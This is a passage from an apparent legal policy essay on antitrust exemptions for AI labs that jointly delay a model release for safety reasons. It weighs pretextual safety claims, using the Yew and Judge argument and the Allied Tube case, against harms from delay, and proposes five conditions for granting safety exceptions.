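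The labs would find it harder to prove why they agreed to the delay. If a sales manager at B wrote that the delay would also let the company finish a long-overdue billing system, a court would probably consider that a benefit of the delay, not its purpose. The purpose would look different if B's chief executive had asked for 60 days because the billing system needed that long, while the filter needed 35. The labs could protect themselves by writing into the agreement that the delay ends once both filters pass an agreed test, or after 60 days at the latest. They could also hold back only the answers about biology, if they could do so reliably. The bill does not require the narrowest possible restriction, but a broad one would make an innocent explanation less believable.

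Now a subscriber sues on behalf of everyone who paid during the delay. If the delay cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month, the labs would owe $120 million after trebling. Each company has to prove the defence for its own actions. Under the bill's wording, A could succeed while B failed because of its billing system.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the delay if the labs fail to prove their defence, or if the delay, however well meant, is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The risks might increase, for example, if customers moved to a third lab whose model has the same ability and no filter. An administration that disliked slowdowns could argue that almost any delay helps China, since Chinese development of dangerous AI is on the list. That argument would be weak against a 60-day delay but stronger against a two-year one. A short delay might also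 be over before a judge ruled.

The bill leaves several gaps that labs could exploit. It sets no maximum length and does not limit renewals, so 60 days could become 300. It keeps the notices secret, which protects details of the pathogen but prevents customers and small competitors from objecting. Its list of conduct that stays illegal, which includes boycotts, applies as written only to sharing information and assistance, so labs could try to defend an agreement to cut off a troublesome customer as a "limit" on the use of AI. The exclusive-purpose test would probably defeat that defense in obvious cases, but Congress could close the gap by extending the list to delays.

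American labs that sell in Europe would need a separate answer under Article 101, because Congress cannot exempt anyone from European law.

### When should the safety measure give way?

A law that forbids a safety measure often protects something worth keeping, and a company that asks for an exception may want it for reasons other than safety. The discussion so far has assumed that the safety measure should take priority.

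Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use safety techniques to escape the burden of laws in two ways, which the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguished in 2003. A company can avoid a law by doing much the same thing in a form the law does not cover, or it can try to change the law. End-to-end encryption protects users' messages and also spares the provider the expense of answering government demands to see them. During consultation on the EU's AI Act, Google said that prioritizing privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's rules on data. Companies can also use evaluations in trying to change the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both called the science of testing models "nascent", and Anthropic's chief executive gave this as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early.

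Their examples show that companies benefit from these arguments, but not that the arguments are false. Yew and Judge say explicitly that the techniques may work as advertised. Encryption does protect messages, and the science of evaluating models was young in 2024. A good safety measure often benefits the company too, so looking for a pure motive won't separate honest requests from pretexts. The exclusive-purpose test in the July bill has the same weakness. It is more useful to ask what the company would be free to do if it were lying.

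Companies have abused safety arguments before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states adopt as law, considered approving plastic pipe for wiring. Steel producers said the pipe could give off toxic fumes in a fire. They also paid for about 230 people to join the association and vote, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that packing the vote in this way was not protected lobbying. The concern about fumes may have been fair, but the companies with the most to lose from plastic pipe decided the vote.

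A related argument is that elected bodies should settle these trade-offs. Most of the laws that obstruct safety measures already balance one group's interests against another's. If a developer could set these laws aside whenever it judged the benefit large enough, it would be deciding, with its own interests at stake, for the rejected applicant, the user whose conversation a stranger reads, or the subscriber who pays for a delayed product. These people did not choose the developer and cannot vote it out. Hanley and Rao take this view of a slowdown, since they offer their structure for safety talks only as a stopgap until "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

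This argument is strongest where legislators considered the measure at issue. Congress debated score adjustments in 1991 and banned them, so an employer that wants separate pass marks should ask Congress to reconsider. The argument is much weaker where nobody foresaw the conflict. Congress could not have weighed the benefits of testing an image generator when it wrote the child abuse statutes, so its silence on such testing is poor evidence of what it would have chosen.

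The usual reply is that waiting for a legislature also harms people. The 100 undetected melanomas are one example. Britain announced its scheme for authorised testers in November 2025, and a developer there still could not use it a year later. Politicians can also easily ignore the people harmed by delay, because they seldom know that a fix existed, whereas a man who loses an interview to a woman with a lower score knows whom to complain to.

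The argument that delay causes harm can also count against a safety measure. If labs hold back a model for 60 days, it might have helped doctors or found flaws in hospital software in that time. Labs that want permission to delay a release can hardly argue that delay is always the greater harm. Urgency is a better argument for temporary permissions, pre-approved plans and regulators who answer within days than for letting the developer decide.

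### What would justify an exception?

These arguments suggest five conditions:

1. No lawful design would achieve nearly the same safety benefit. Otherwise the exception mainly saves the company trouble.
2. The legislature has not already considered the measure and rejected it. If it has, the company's remedy is to persuade it to change its mind.
3. The exception names the danger, the permitted acts and an end date or review date. A general permission to act "for safety" would have covered the steel producers.
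4. Somebody outside the company can check the claim, preferably before the company acts. Where there is no time for that, the company should keep records and bear the burden of proof.
5. People who lose from the measure keep a remedy if the company abuses the exception.

Direct testing for abuse images does well on all five criteria if testers who break their conditions lose their protection. Separate pass marks for men and women fail the first two. Secretly giving some users worse answers fails the fourth almost by definition.

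The 60-day delay is harder to judge. It addresses a specific danger, the labs would have the burden of proof, and subscribers could still sue. Whether an alternative would work depends on how quickly the labs can put the filter in place. A lab that could block the dangerous answers at once would not need its rival's agreement. But if the filter takes weeks, a lab that waits alone may lose customers to a competitor with the same flaw, so an agreement could secure a delay that separate decisions might not. Congress could make the exemption considerably safer by limiting each delay to 90 days, requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the danger before any renewal, and requiring the notice to be published, without the technical details, once the delay ends.
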